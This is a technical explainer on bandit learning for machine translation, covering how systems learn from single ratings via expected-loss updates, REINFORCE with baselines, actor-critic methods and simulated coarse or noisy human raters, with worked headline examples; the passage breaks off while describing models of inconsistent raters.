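# Bandit learning for machine translation from human ratings

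## What a single rating tells a translation system

Bandit learning improves a machine translation system using only ratings of its output. The system translates a sentence, a person or a program rates that translation, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system according to the rating. The algorithm receives neither a correct translation nor ratings of other translations the system might have produced. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy first presented an algorithm for this situation in 2015 and described it again in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016). Researchers at Heidelberg University, the University of Maryland, Amazon and eBay worked on the problem until about 2021. In most of their experiments, a program computed the rating from a human translation hidden from the system. A few experiments collected ratings from people,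 including eBay customers and paid students.

### Learning from references, and what they cost

A translation system ordinarily learns from pairs of sentences: one in the source language, and a translation of it that a person wrote, the reference translation. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, describe the standard procedure for neural systems, in which a neural network generates the translation word by word. The network reads the source sentence and, at each position in the translation, gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. Training raises the probability of the word that stands at that position in the reference. For a source sentence x and a reference y of T words, the quantity to increase is

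log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T−1)

added up over all the pairs. A twenty-word reference therefore gives the network twenty corrections, one per word, each with the right answer attached. Statistical systems, the older kind, choose among candidate translations by a weighted sum of features, and their builders likewise tune the weights against references.

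Writing reference translations takes professional skill, and so does post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) argues that a bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than they could write one, and that non-experts, some of whom know only one of the two languages, can rate translations even more cheaply. A website that shows translations to its users can collect ratings for free. Facebook, for example, let its users give a translation one to five stars. Sometimes a rating is the most feedback a user can give, as when someone listening to a live speech through a simultaneous translation system has no time to correct it.

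Users don't have to rate translations deliberately. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017), a report on a competition in which several teams trained systems on the same data, suggests inferring a score from users' behaviour. A user who copies the translated text probably found it good, and one who corrects it probably did not.

All of this is plausible, but these four papers assume it. Each used simulated raters, so none of the researchers timed or paid a human rater.

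### The bandit loop

Learning from ratings proceeds in rounds, and each round has the same steps:

1. A source sentence arrives.
2. The system outputs one translation.
3. A score for that translation comes back.
4. The learning algorithm updates the system, and the next sentence arrives.

The competition's organisers enforced this order in software. A team could fetch a new sentence only after submitting its translation of the current one, and could get a score for only one translation of each sentence.

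The term "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. In the textbook problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines, pulls one arm per round, and tries to win as much as possible without knowing beforehand which machine pays best. Each pull gives information about only that machine. Similarly, an online advertising site shows a visitor one advertisement and learns whether the visitor clicks on it, but not how the visitor would have responded to the others. In translation, the candidate translations correspond to the machines and advertisements, and the rating corresponds to the payout and the click.

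Suppose the system translates the German headline *Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt* as "heavy storm over the capital". The table shows what information each kind of feedback would give the learning algorithm.

| Signal | What the person does | What the algorithm receives |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Translates the headline from scratch | "heavy thunderstorm over the capital" |
| Post-edit | Corrects the system's output | The corrected headline, with "storm" marked as the word to change |
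| Rating | Reads the output and scores it | Four stars out of five |

The algorithm cannot locate the error from a four-star rating. The missing star might be due to a wrong noun, clumsy word order, an omission, or a rater who never gives five. The rating also doesn't point to "thunderstorm".

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a twenty-word sentence can take 50,000²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁴. The algorithm gets to test one of them. A rating of one to five stars carries at most about 2.3 bits of information, while singling out one string among 10⁹⁴ takes about 312. This comparison overstates the difficulty, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish that a trained system already gives almost no probability, and because most sentences have many acceptable translations. Still, each rating moves the system only a little, so it needs a great many of them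 to learn.

A system can learn more from each round by asking for two judgments. Researchers had already studied "dueling bandits", which try two options and learn which did better, and in theory two scores per round bring learning close to the speed of full supervision. In their original paper, Sokolov and colleagues objected that this doubles the feedback needed and that a hurried user might not give it. They also wrote that nobody should expect learning from ratings to beat learning from references, since they meant the method for situations where references do not exist.

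### Exploration and exploitation

In each round, the system can either exploit, by outputting the translation it currently ranks highest, or explore, by trying another in case it earns a better score. Exploitation is the safe option for the reader, but a system that only exploits may never collect a rating for a better translation further down its list. A system that only explores shows its users poor translations and makes no use of what it has learned. The advertising site faces the same dilemma with a new advertisement, because it can find out how popular the advertisement is only by showing it.

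Translation algorithms mostly leave the choice between exploring and exploiting to chance. The system draws a translation at random according to the probabilities it assigns to all possible outputs, and the update then makes that translation more or less likely, depending on its score. Kreutzer and colleagues explain that the shape of the distribution determines how much the system explores. If nearly all the probability is on one translation, the system almost always draws it, which is exploitation. If the probability is spread evenly, the output is close to random. Ideally the distribution starts out fairly broad and narrows as ratings accumulate, until it fits what the user wants.

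Exploration has a drawback that ordinary training does not, because a real user would read the experimental translations. Nguyen and colleagues therefore define the goal as a high total reward over all rounds, so a bad translation during learning counts against the method even if the final system is excellent.

### Scoring without a rater

Nearly all the experiments needed a number that could play the part of the user's judgment, and they took it from automatic measures that the field already used for testing systems. The best known is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explain with the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU counts how many of the output's single words also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words.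 Each count becomes a fraction p₁ to p₄ of the sequences in the output, and a word that the output repeats earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. The score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. In that case it is exp(1 − r/c), with r the length of the reference and c that of the output. Scores run from 0 to 1, and papers usually multiply them by 100 and speak of "BLEU points".

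Standard BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, but a learning algorithm needs a score for each translation as it comes. Sentence BLEU provides one by applying the same formula to a single sentence. In the headline example, suppose the reference is "heavy thunderstorm over the capital" and the output is "heavy storm over the capital". The output matches the reference on four of five words, two of four word pairs, one of three three-word sequences, and zero of two four-word sequences. Because BLEU multiplies these fractions, the score is zero, although the translation is nearly right.

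To avoid this, researchers smooth the counts, and the result depends heavily on how they do it. In the competition, Sokolov and colleagues replaced a count of zero with 0.01, which gives the headline (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.33 × 0.005)^¼, or about 0.16. Nguyen and colleagues added one to the counts, which gives about 0.53 when applied to sequences of two or more words.

A second measure, TER (translation edit rate), is an error rate, so lower is better. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A study of translation edit rate with targeted human annotation*, define it as the amount of editing a person would have to do to make the output match the reference exactly. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, as does moving a run of words to another place, and TER divides the edits by the length of the reference. The headline needs one replacement in five words, so its TER is 0.20. Here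 it is beside two other possible outputs:

| Output | Sentence BLEU (0.01 for zero) | Sentence BLEU (add one) | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| heavy storm over the capital | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| heavy thunderstorm over the harbour | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| violent storm above the capital | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

The headline about the harbour puts the weather in the wrong place and gets the best BLEU score of the three. The last one is a fair translation but shares few words with the reference, and all three measures rank it lowest. Errors of this sort partly cancel out over a large test set, which is why BLEU served well for comparing systems. Papineni and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 with the judgments of English speakers on Chinese-to-English translation, and 0.96 with those of bilingual judges. But they were comparing five translators (three machines and two people) over fifty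 sentences. Their result gives little assurance about the score of a single headline, which is all that a bandit learner gets.

### Simulated ratings

A simulated rating is a reward that a program computes by comparing the output with a reference translation hidden from the learner. This design was standard in bandit research before it was applied to translation. Large collections of references exist, and scoring against them adds almost no expense. Researchers can run an experiment five times and average the results, as both the Heidelberg and Maryland groups did, without burdening raters. They can also train a second system on the references in the ordinary way to measure how far the learner falls short of full supervision.

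The simulation leaves out most of the difficulties of learning from human ratings. Nguyen and colleagues at Maryland observed that all the earlier work they knew of rewarded the system with exactly the score it was supposed to optimise, which they called "highly unrealistic". Real ratings may not track that score. They also come in coarse steps such as stars or thumbs, they vary from one rater to the next, and some raters are consistently harsh or generous. The group built crude models of the last three faults into its simulations.

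Simulated ratings also limit what a good result would prove, in two ways. First, when the reward is sentence BLEU and the final test is BLEU, the system is trained on nearly the same measure it is tested on. A gain shows that the algorithm can improve on a target measure by learning from single scores, but not that readers would prefer the new translations. Second, each simulated score is computed from a hidden reference translation, while learning from ratings is meant for cases where these expensive references are missing. The score therefore contains information from a professional translator's work that a customer's star rating would not.

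### Starting from a trained system

Bandit learning for neural translation needs what Kreutzer and colleagues call a warm start, although they note that simpler tasks, such as recognising characters in images, had allowed learning from scratch. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so the translations it samples are random strings of words. Practically all of them score close to zero, which gives the algorithm no direction for improvement. Researchers therefore first train a system on reference translations in the usual way, until it is decent but still has room to improve, and only then switch to ratings.

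The obvious source of reference translations for this first stage is whatever text is plentiful. In their 2015 work, Sokolov and colleagues trained a statistical system on European Parliament proceedings, then collected simulated ratings on news commentary. The Heidelberg group's neural experiments also started with the proceedings and moved to news commentary and TED talks. The Amazon competition went from mostly news text to product descriptions. Improving a system trained on one kind of text so that it handles another is called domain adaptation, and in these experiments it is inseparable from bandit learning.

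The combination is realistic, since a company with a general-purpose translator and a new type of text is a likely user of such a method. It also affects how to interpret the gains. A system trained on parliamentary debates can improve on any new material in easy ways, such as by preferring shorter sentences, and a few weak signals may be enough to find these improvements. However, people can only rate translations that the system produces, so a term it gives almost no probability will not appear for anyone to reward.

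Nguyen and colleagues are the exception, because they used TED talks for both stages. More than 95 per cent of the sentences in their rating stage had already appeared, with references, in the first stage. Gains on those sentences mainly reflect how well the system can use ratings to revise translations of sentences it has already seen, and the researchers used separate test sets to check whether the improvement carried over to new ones.

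## 2015 to early 2017: learning from one simulated score per translation

The first bandit algorithm for translation adjusted only fifteen numbers. Sokolov and colleagues used it to try to adapt a French-to-English statistical system, tuned on European Parliament debates, to news commentary. The system had already produced a list of 5,000 candidate translations for each French sentence, and the algorithm learned to rerank them, or put them in a better order. It could move a good translation up the list but could not create a new one. After each choice, a program returned a single loss, 1 minus the sentence BLEU of the chosen candidate, so 0 meant a perfect match with the hidden reference translation and 1 meant no match.

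### The expected loss and its one-sample update

The system described each candidate y for a source sentence x by fifteen features, written φ(x, y). Some came from language models and measured how fluent the English was, others came from the translation model, and one depended on the number of words. A vector of weights w set how much each feature counted, and a log-linear model turned the result into probabilities:

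p_w(y | x) = exp(w · φ(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here w · φ(x, y) is the weighted sum of the features. Dividing by Z(x), the total of the exponentials over all candidates, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The goal was the lowest expected loss, meaning the average loss of translations drawn at random from the model. With Δ(y) for the loss of candidate y, the quantity to minimise is

J(w) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y p_w(y | x) Δ(y)

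Finding the exact slope of J would take a loss for every candidate on the list. A bandit learner has one. It therefore draws one candidate ỹ according to the model's probabilities, receives Δ(ỹ), and changes the weights by

w ← w − γ Δ(ỹ) (φ(x, ỹ) − φ̄(x))

where γ is the size of the step and φ̄(x) is the average of the candidates' features, each weighted by its probability. The average needs no ratings, because the model alone determines it. The update moves the weights away from whatever sets the sampled candidate apart from the average one, and it moves them further when the loss is higher.

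For example, suppose the list holds three candidate translations of the headline from the previous section, and the model has two features, fluency and word choice, with weights 1 and 0. The feature values are invented. Each loss is 1 minus the sentence BLEU score given earlier, using the version that replaces zero counts with 0.01.

| Candidate | Fluency | Word choice | Weighted sum | Probability | Loss |
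|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: heavy storm over the capital | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| B: heavy thunderstorm over the capital | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.21 | 0 |
| C: violent storm above the capital | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.96 |

The average features are 1.58 for fluency and 1.00 for word choice. If the algorithm draws A, the difference from the average is (0.42, 0). Multiplying by the loss of 0.84 gives (0.36, 0), and with a step size of 1 the weights go from (1, 0) to (0.64, 0). The other two draws work the same way:

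| Candidate drawn | New weights | New probability of A | of B | of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.64, 0) | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| C | (1.55, 0.96) | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

When the algorithm draws A, it shifts probability from A to B and C equally, even though C is a worse translation than B, because it has no information about either. Drawing C reduces C's probability almost to zero and raises the probabilities of A and B. Drawing B, the correct translation, changes nothing because its loss is zero. Only the average update over many draws points in the right direction. Averaging the three updates in proportion to how often each draw occurs moves the model's weights to about (0.91, 0.20) and lowers the expected loss from 0.69 to 0.63.

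Sokolov and colleagues used this property to prove that the procedure converges. Because the average update equals the true slope of J and the updates stay bounded in size, the weights settle at a point where the slope is zero, provided the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, such as 1/t in round t. The proof covers the expected loss over all sentences the system might receive, so it applies to unseen text too. However, J is not convex, so it can have several valleys, and the algorithm may settle in a shallow one. The proof also does not estimate how many rounds convergence takes.

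### What the 2015 experiment achieved

Training made 100 passes over 43,194 news commentary sentences, and the test used 2,007 others. The unadapted system scored 25.79 BLEU. Learning from single scores raised this to 27.05, and tuning the same system on 1,057 news sentences with reference translations raised it to 28.54. Learning from single scores therefore gave a little under half the improvement of tuning on references.

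For comparison, the researchers adapted a dueling-bandit algorithm to translation. It shifts the weights slightly in a random direction, compares the top translations under the old and new weights, and keeps the shift if the new translation has the lower loss. It reached 27.31 and improved more smoothly over the rounds. Sokolov and colleagues concluded that sentence BLEU is hard to learn from when only one score arrives per round. For later work, they proposed using graded human judgments or the number of edits a person needs to correct the output.

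Both algorithms needed a lot of feedback. One hundred passes over 43,194 sentences require 4.3 million scores, which would take a person about 12,000 hours at ten seconds each. The reranker with fifteen weights could be improved more with just 1,057 reference translations.

### 2016: comparisons and cross-entropy

In *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP* (2016), Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues described the slow learning as a drawback, because real users would never supply that many ratings. They also objected to absolute scores as "arguably harder to elicit from human users than relative judgements", citing the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 work on comparative judgment. They did not test this premise on translation raters, but Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler later did in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence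 Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

The 2016 work added two algorithms to the original one. In one of them, pairwise preference learning, the system outputs two translations and the rater compares them. The first comes from the ordinary model, and the second comes from the same model with the sign of every weight reversed, which makes the lowest-ranked translations the most likely. In the headline example, the reversed model would output A only 16 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for the ordinary one. The system updates its weights only if the rater prefers the second translation, which means the system's ranking was wrong.

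Binary feedback is 1 when the second translation is better and 0 otherwise, so a rater only has to pick one. Continuous feedback is the difference between the two losses, so a rater would have to judge how much better the second one is. The update takes the difference between the two translations' features, subtracts the average difference over all pairs, and multiplies the result by the feedback. Suppose the two outputs are A and B and the rater prefers B. With the same step size as before, the weights go from (1, 0) to (0.42, 1), and the probability of "heavy thunderstorm" rises from 0.21 to 0.59. This one comparison puts B in first place, which no single draw in the original algorithm had done.

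The other new algorithm, bandit cross-entropy minimisation, needs one score for one translation, as before. It uses the gain g, which is 1 minus the loss, and divides it by the probability of the translation that the system drew:

w ← w + γ (g(ỹ) / p_w(ỹ | x)) (φ(x, ỹ) − φ̄(x))

The researchers chose this objective because it is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one, and standard theory predicts faster learning for convex objectives. Its weakness is that it divides by the translation's probability, which is unreliable early in training. A translation with a gain of 0.5 gets a weight of 50 if its probability was 0.01 and 500 if it was 0.001. In the translation experiments, the researchers therefore treated any probability below 0.005 as 0.005.

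A companion paper by Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, worked out the convergence rates. For the expected loss and pairwise objectives, the number of rounds grows with 1/ε², where ε is the accuracy required of the solution, so a solution ten times as accurate can take a hundred times as many rounds. For cross-entropy, with a small added penalty on large weights, the number grows with 1/ε, and ten times the accuracy takes ten times the rounds. (The two results measure accuracy differently. The first bounds the squared slope, the second the distance from the best possible value.)

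Pairwise learning was still the fastest in the experiments. The task was again to adapt a French-to-English system from parliamentary debates to news, but this time the system produced new translations after every update and had about 200,000 features.

| Algorithm | What the rater supplies | Rounds to the best development score | Test BLEU | Variance of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | A score for one translation | 370,000 | 26.7 | 0.0003 |
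| Pairwise, binary | A choice between two translations | 115,000 | 27.3 | 0.00004 |
| Cross-entropy | A score for one translation | 281,000 | 27.1 | 35 |

The unadapted system scored 26.5, and the one tuned on news references scored 28.3. Sokolov and colleagues proposed that noisy updates could cancel the theoretical advantage of the convex objective, cross-entropy, because theoretical rates leave out constant factors such as the variance of the updates. As the last column shows, this variance was about 100,000 times as high for cross-entropy as for expected loss, and eight times as high for expected loss as for pairwise learning.

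Pairwise learning also kept an advantage after accounting for the rater's effort. Comparing two translations means reading both, so 115,000 comparisons involve 230,000 translations, still well below 370,000. But the researchers tuned the step size separately for each algorithm, and the step size for pairwise learning was ten times as large as for expected loss, which probably explains some of the difference in speed. When they ran all the algorithms with the same step size and measured how far each was from convergence, pairwise learning was again ahead on translation.

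The group also tested the algorithms on text classification, reading handwritten words, and finding noun phrases in sentences. Pairwise learning reached its best result in the fewest rounds on all three tasks, but the other algorithms sometimes ended with better results. On handwriting, its lowest error rate was 0.33, against 0.26 for the two others, and expected loss was slightly better at finding noun phrases.

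All the comparisons came from sentence BLEU. The translation with the higher score won, so the comparisons were always consistent and could separate two translations that a person would call equal. Pairwise learning therefore benefited from perfectly accurate comparisons, although the argument for it rested on how people compare translations.

### Moving to neural translation

By 2017 neural systems were replacing statistical ones, and Kreutzer and colleagues carried the method over. A neural network has no short list of features. It has a large set of parameters θ that together determine the probability of each next word. Still, the expected loss makes sense for any model that assigns probabilities to translations, and its slope takes a simple form. Write r(y) for the reward, the negative of the loss. The expected reward for a source sentence is Σ_y p_θ(y | x) r(y), and its slope is

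∇ Σ_y p_θ(y | x) r(y) = Σ_y r(y) ∇p_θ(y | x) = Σ_y p_θ(y | x) r(y) ∇log p_θ(y | x)

The last step uses the fact that the slope of a logarithm, ∇log p, equals ∇p divided by p. The final expression is an average over translations drawn from the model, and a single draw estimates it:

θ ← θ + γ r(ỹ) ∇log p_θ(ỹ | x)

This is the REINFORCE algorithm, a policy gradient method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The 2015 update is a special case, because ∇log p_w(ỹ | x) equals φ(x, ỹ) − φ̄(x) for a log-linear model.

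The log-probability of a translation is a sum over its words, and the same reward multiplies every term. If "heavy storm over the capital" receives a reward, the network raises the probability of both "storm" and "capital", even if one of them is wrong. Separating the wrong word from the right ones takes many more samples. In the same year, the Maryland group used a second network, a critic, to estimate the value of each word separately.

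### Why the average reward matters

The reward in the neural experiments was never negative. An update with a positive reward raises the probability of the translation the network has just produced, so even a poor translation becomes more likely. The 2015 algorithm instead used a loss that was never negative, which made every imperfect translation less likely.

On average neither matters. Better translations get a larger push, and as the probabilities must add up to 1, the others give way. With a limited number of samples, though, the network spends many updates reinforcing bad output that it happened to draw. The remedy is to subtract the average of all past rewards:

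θ ← θ + γ (r(ỹ) − r̄) ∇log p_θ(ỹ | x)

Now a translation that scores below the average becomes less likely, and one that scores above it becomes more likely.

In the example of the three headlines, the rewards are the sentence BLEU scores of 0.16 for A, 1 for B and 0.04 for C. For simplicity, suppose the network has one adjustable number for each candidate, starts with the same probabilities as before, and takes a step of size 1. The average reward under the starting probabilities is 0.31.

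| Candidate drawn | Reward | Its probability before | After, with the raw reward | After, with the average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: heavy storm over the capital | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B: heavy thunderstorm over the capital | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| C: violent storm above the capital | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

With the raw reward, every candidate becomes more likely when drawn. After the subtraction, only the correct one does.

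Subtracting the average leaves the direction of learning unchanged, because the average of ∇log p over the model's own translations is always zero: the probabilities sum to 1, and the slope of a constant is zero. What changes is the noise. Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate. If X is a noisy estimate and Y is a quantity that rises and falls with X and has a known average of zero, then X − cY has the same average as X, and its variance is

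Var(X − cY) = Var(X) + c² Var(Y) − 2c Cov(X, Y)

which is smaller than Var(X) as long as X and Y are closely enough related. Here Y is ∇log p multiplied by the average reward. In the headline example, the subtraction cuts the variance of the update by about half.

In the example, 0.31 was the average score for that one sentence, but Kreutzer and colleagues kept a running average over all earlier sentences. The translations of a hard sentence may all score below that average, so even the best one becomes less likely when it is sampled. With an easy sentence, even the worst translation may become more likely.

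They also tested ∇log p as a second control variate, scaled by a factor they estimated separately for each parameter. It hardly changed the results.

### The neural experiments

Kreutzer and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on 1.6 million French–English sentence pairs from the European Parliament. They then adapted it separately to news commentary, using about 40,000 sentences, and to TED talks, using 153,000. They allowed up to twenty passes through the data, ran each experiment twice and averaged the results.

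The reward was gGLEU, a metric related to BLEU that Google researchers had recently introduced for scoring single sentences. It counts the word sequences that the output and the reference share, divides that count separately by the number of sequences in the output and the number in the reference, and keeps the smaller fraction. The final test still used BLEU.

Parliamentary debates lack many of the words in news and talks. The group tried two remedies. One version copied an unknown word from the French sentence, or substituted a dictionary translation. Another built rare words from fragments, and its BLEU scores were:

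| Training | News commentary | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament data only | 27.20 | 24.35 |
| Then single scores, raw reward | 30.09 | 28.54 |
| Then single scores, average subtracted | 31.28 | 30.24 |

The gains in the last row are 4.08 and 5.89 points. The 5.89-point gain is the largest in the paper, partly because the version with word fragments started from a lower score. The version that copied unknown words gained 5.85 points on TED talks and ended slightly higher, at 30.44. In the earlier work, statistical systems had gained at most 0.82 points on news.

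Training on references was still better. A network trained on the parliament data and then on the news references reached 33.31, so learning from single scores achieved about two thirds of the improvement that references gave on news. For TED talks, a network trained only on the 153,000 TED references scored 32.81.

Networks that train further on a new kind of text tend to get worse on the old kind. The score on parliamentary text fell from 31.81 to 27.14 after training on the news references, but only to 29.88 after learning from single scores. A company that still needs its translator for the original material could reasonably accept a result a few points lower on the new text to limit that loss.

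Pairwise learning did not repeat its earlier success. On news it needed 8,000 to 22,000 rounds, compared with more than 300,000 for learning from single scores, but it gained at most 1.79 points. On TED talks it gained practically nothing. Part of the difficulty was that a neural network produces nonsense if it picks its least likely word at every position, whereas a statistical model with reversed weights produces its lowest-ranked candidates, which are still translations. The researchers therefore sampled the word at one random position from the reversed probabilities and the rest from the ordinary ones.

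### Whether the rewards caused the gains

Training a network on its own output changes it in ways unrelated to the rewards. For instance, it exposes the network to new source sentences and raises the probability of words that were already likely. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that the second effect might explain much of the improvement credited to REINFORCE and similar methods. In a simplified model of a single word choice, they gave every word a reward of 1. This should leave the probabilities unchanged on average, but single updates were overwhelmingly more likely to increase the probability of the top ten words than to decrease it.

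They also found limits to exploration. They gave the correct word a reward of 2, ten leading words a reward of 1, and all others 0. If the correct word started in second place, REINFORCE eventually put it first. If it started third or fourth, it was still not first after 100,000 updates, and if it started lower, its probability hardly changed in a million updates. In a real German-to-English system, the correct word was outside the top three in about half of all cases. Learning from rewards raised that system's BLEU score only from 30.31 to 30.73.

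Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested the objection on domain adaptation. They trained a German-to-English network on general text and adapted it to TED talks with one simulated score per translation. The network started at 20.35 BLEU and reached 22.62 with the raw reward and 24.53 with the average reward subtracted. It stayed at 20.35 when the reward was constant or when it trained on its own translations without any reward. Lowering the learning rate raised BLEU by only about 0.1 in those two cases. Training on the reference translations gave 29.38.

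Kiegeland and Kreutzer ran the constant-reward control that the 2017 experiments lacked, and their result makes it likely that the rewards produced most of the gain in those experiments. Their findings conflict less than they seem to with those of Choshen and colleagues, who took their rewarded sentences from the data on which they had first trained the network, so it had little left to learn from the rewards. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer did the same, their gains also shrank, to about half a point at best.

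The 2021 experiments also showed that the advice to explore does not always hold. Making the network's choices more random lowered the gain on unfamiliar text (21.58 instead of 22.62), and making them less random raised it (23.82). A network that knows little about the new text draws too many bad translations if it explores freely.

Results on subtracting a baseline varied as well. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) compared several such techniques on large translation tasks with references and saw no benefit from a learned baseline, in which a second model predicts the reward to subtract. In the blog post *RL in NMT*, the Heidelberg University group behind the bandit work called it perhaps "a bit overhasty" to conclude that baselines are unnecessary, since they had been useful in other experiments.

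### What the simulated scores assumed

In all these experiments a fixed formula scored the translations, so the same translation always got the same score. Subtracting the average score depends on this consistency, because it separates good translations from bad ones only if 0.4 means the same thing in round 500,000 as in round 500. If the scores came from a series of raters with different standards, the average would shift for reasons unrelated to the translations.

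The 2015 and 2016 experiments used BLEU as both the reward and the test metric. The 2017 experiment came close to this. Its reward was gGLEU, which the researchers chose because it tracks BLEU well over a whole test set.

The simulations also never ran out of scores. The largest neural gain on news, 4.08 points, took 755,000 scores, or about nineteen for each sentence. At ten seconds each, that many ratings would take about 2,100 hours. This is far fewer than the 4.3 million scores of 2015, but ordinary use would be unlikely to produce so many, and few users would rate the same sentence nineteen times.

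The experiments used reference translations to decide when to stop learning, as well as to compute the reward. In 2016 the researchers chose each algorithm's stopping point by measuring BLEU on 1,064 news sentences with references, and the neural experiments used a similar set. A developer without references would need another way to decide when to stop.

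## 2017: simulated raters that are coarse, inconsistent and biased

People who rate translations choose from a handful of stars, disagree with each other, and differ in strictness, unlike the fixed formulas that scored translations in the Heidelberg experiments. Nguyen and colleagues modelled these three faults and presented the results at a conference in Copenhagen in September 2017. A program still calculated each score from a hidden reference translation, but it distorted the score before passing it to the learning algorithm. The group also developed NED-A2C, an algorithm that replaces the running average reward with a prediction from a second neural network.

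### A separate baseline for each word

Subtracting a running average from the reward penalises good translations of hard sentences, so NED-A2C instead subtracts the expected score for the particular sentence, given the words produced so far. The method adapts advantage actor-critic, which Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) had tested on Atari video games in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The actor is the translation network, which picks the words, and the critic is the second network, which predicts the reward. The advantage is the reward minus this prediction.

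Each round has five steps:

1. The translation network receives a source sentence x and draws one translation ŷ, word by word.
2. One score R(ŷ) comes back for the whole translation.
3. At each position t, the critic predicts that score from the source sentence and the words before position t. This prediction is V(ŷ_<t).
4. The translation network changes its parameters by θ ← θ + γ Σ_t (R(ŷ) − V(ŷ_<t)) ∇log p_θ(ŷ_t | ŷ_<t, x).
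5. The critic changes its own parameters to reduce its squared error, Σ_t (V(ŷ_<t) − R(ŷ))².

For example, suppose the network translates the German headline as "heavy storm over the capital" and receives a score of 0.53, the translation's sentence BLEU with add-one smoothing. The critic's predictions in this table are invented.

| Word | Critic's prediction before the word | Score minus prediction |
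|---|---|---|
| heavy | 0.50 | +0.03 |
| storm | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| over | 0.48 | +0.05 |
| the | 0.50 | +0.03 |
| capital | 0.52 | +0.01 |

After "heavy", the critic predicts a reward of 0.60, because the network often continues with "thunderstorm" and scores well. The translation earns less, so the update makes "storm" less likely there. After "storm", the critic's prediction drops, and the update makes the remaining words slightly more likely. REINFORCE with a running average would have changed the probabilities of all five words in the same direction.

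A single round can still penalise the wrong word, because the final score also depends on the words that come later. If the sentence had ended with "harbour", the lower score would have counted against "storm" as well. The algorithm separates good words from bad ones only on average, over many translations.

The critic doesn't need to be accurate for the method to work. Its prediction for each position uses only the earlier words, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, just as subtracting an average reward does. A poor critic only makes the updates noisier. Training both networks on a batch of 64 sentences took 41 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for ordinary training on references.

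### Why an earlier critic failed

The Maryland group first tried a more ambitious critic. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, had used it to train a German-to-English system on TED talks with reference translations. At each position, their critic estimates a value Q for every word in the vocabulary, namely the score the system can expect if it writes that word next. The update then adjusts all the words at once:

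Σ_t Σ_a Q(a; ŷ_<t) ∇p_θ(a | ŷ_<t, x)

where a runs over the vocabulary, which had 22,822 English words in this experiment. One sampled translation therefore teaches the network about words it did not choose. The drawback is that the values come from the critic, so any errors in them go directly into the translation network.

Bahdanau and colleagues used reference translations to keep these errors small. Their critic took the reference as an input, so it could predict which next words would lead to a high score. They also computed BLEU on the unfinished translation after every word and used the change as that word's reward. A bandit learner has no reference to give the critic and receives only one score, after the translation is finished.

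The critic also overestimated the values of rare words, because the system rarely tried them and so never corrected the estimates. The researchers added a penalty that pulled all the values at a position towards their average. Without it, the best validation BLEU fell from 23.16 to 20.55.

Nguyen and colleagues could not get reasonable results when they adapted this design to ratings. They blamed the lack of both references and per-word rewards, and noted that Bahdanau and colleagues had also seen performance fall when the reward came only at the end. But that fall was small, from 23.16 to 22.61, and the critic in that test still had access to the reference. The loss of the references, alone or combined with the delayed reward, was therefore probably the main cause of the poor results. Neither group published a test that removed only the references.

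NED-A2C avoids the problem because its critic makes one prediction per position instead of one for each of 50,000 words. Rare words hardly affect that prediction because they contribute to it only in proportion to their probability. There was already some evidence that this might be enough. When Bahdanau and colleagues used their critic only to supply the baseline for REINFORCE, the German system scored 22.24 BLEU, compared with 21.66 for the full method and 19.33 for ordinary training. On a much larger English-to-French dataset, however, the full method scored higher, 30.85 to 29.83.

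### Three models of an imperfect rater

The simulation starts with a score s between 0 and 1, the translation's sentence BLEU with add-one smoothing, which represents the average judgment of experts. The program then distorts s in one of three ways. The example for all three is the translation "violent storm above the capital", which has a sentence BLEU of 0.34.

**Coarse ratings.** The program rounds the score to one of g + 1 evenly spaced values:

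s′ = round(g × s) / g

With g = 5, the product for the example is 1.7, which rounds to 2 and gives 0.4. A five-star scale corresponds to g = 4, and thumbs up or down to g = 1, where any translation that scores below 0.5 gets a zero.

**Inconsistent ratings.** The program draws a score at random from a normal distribution centred on the true one:

s′ ~ Normal(s, λσ(s)²)

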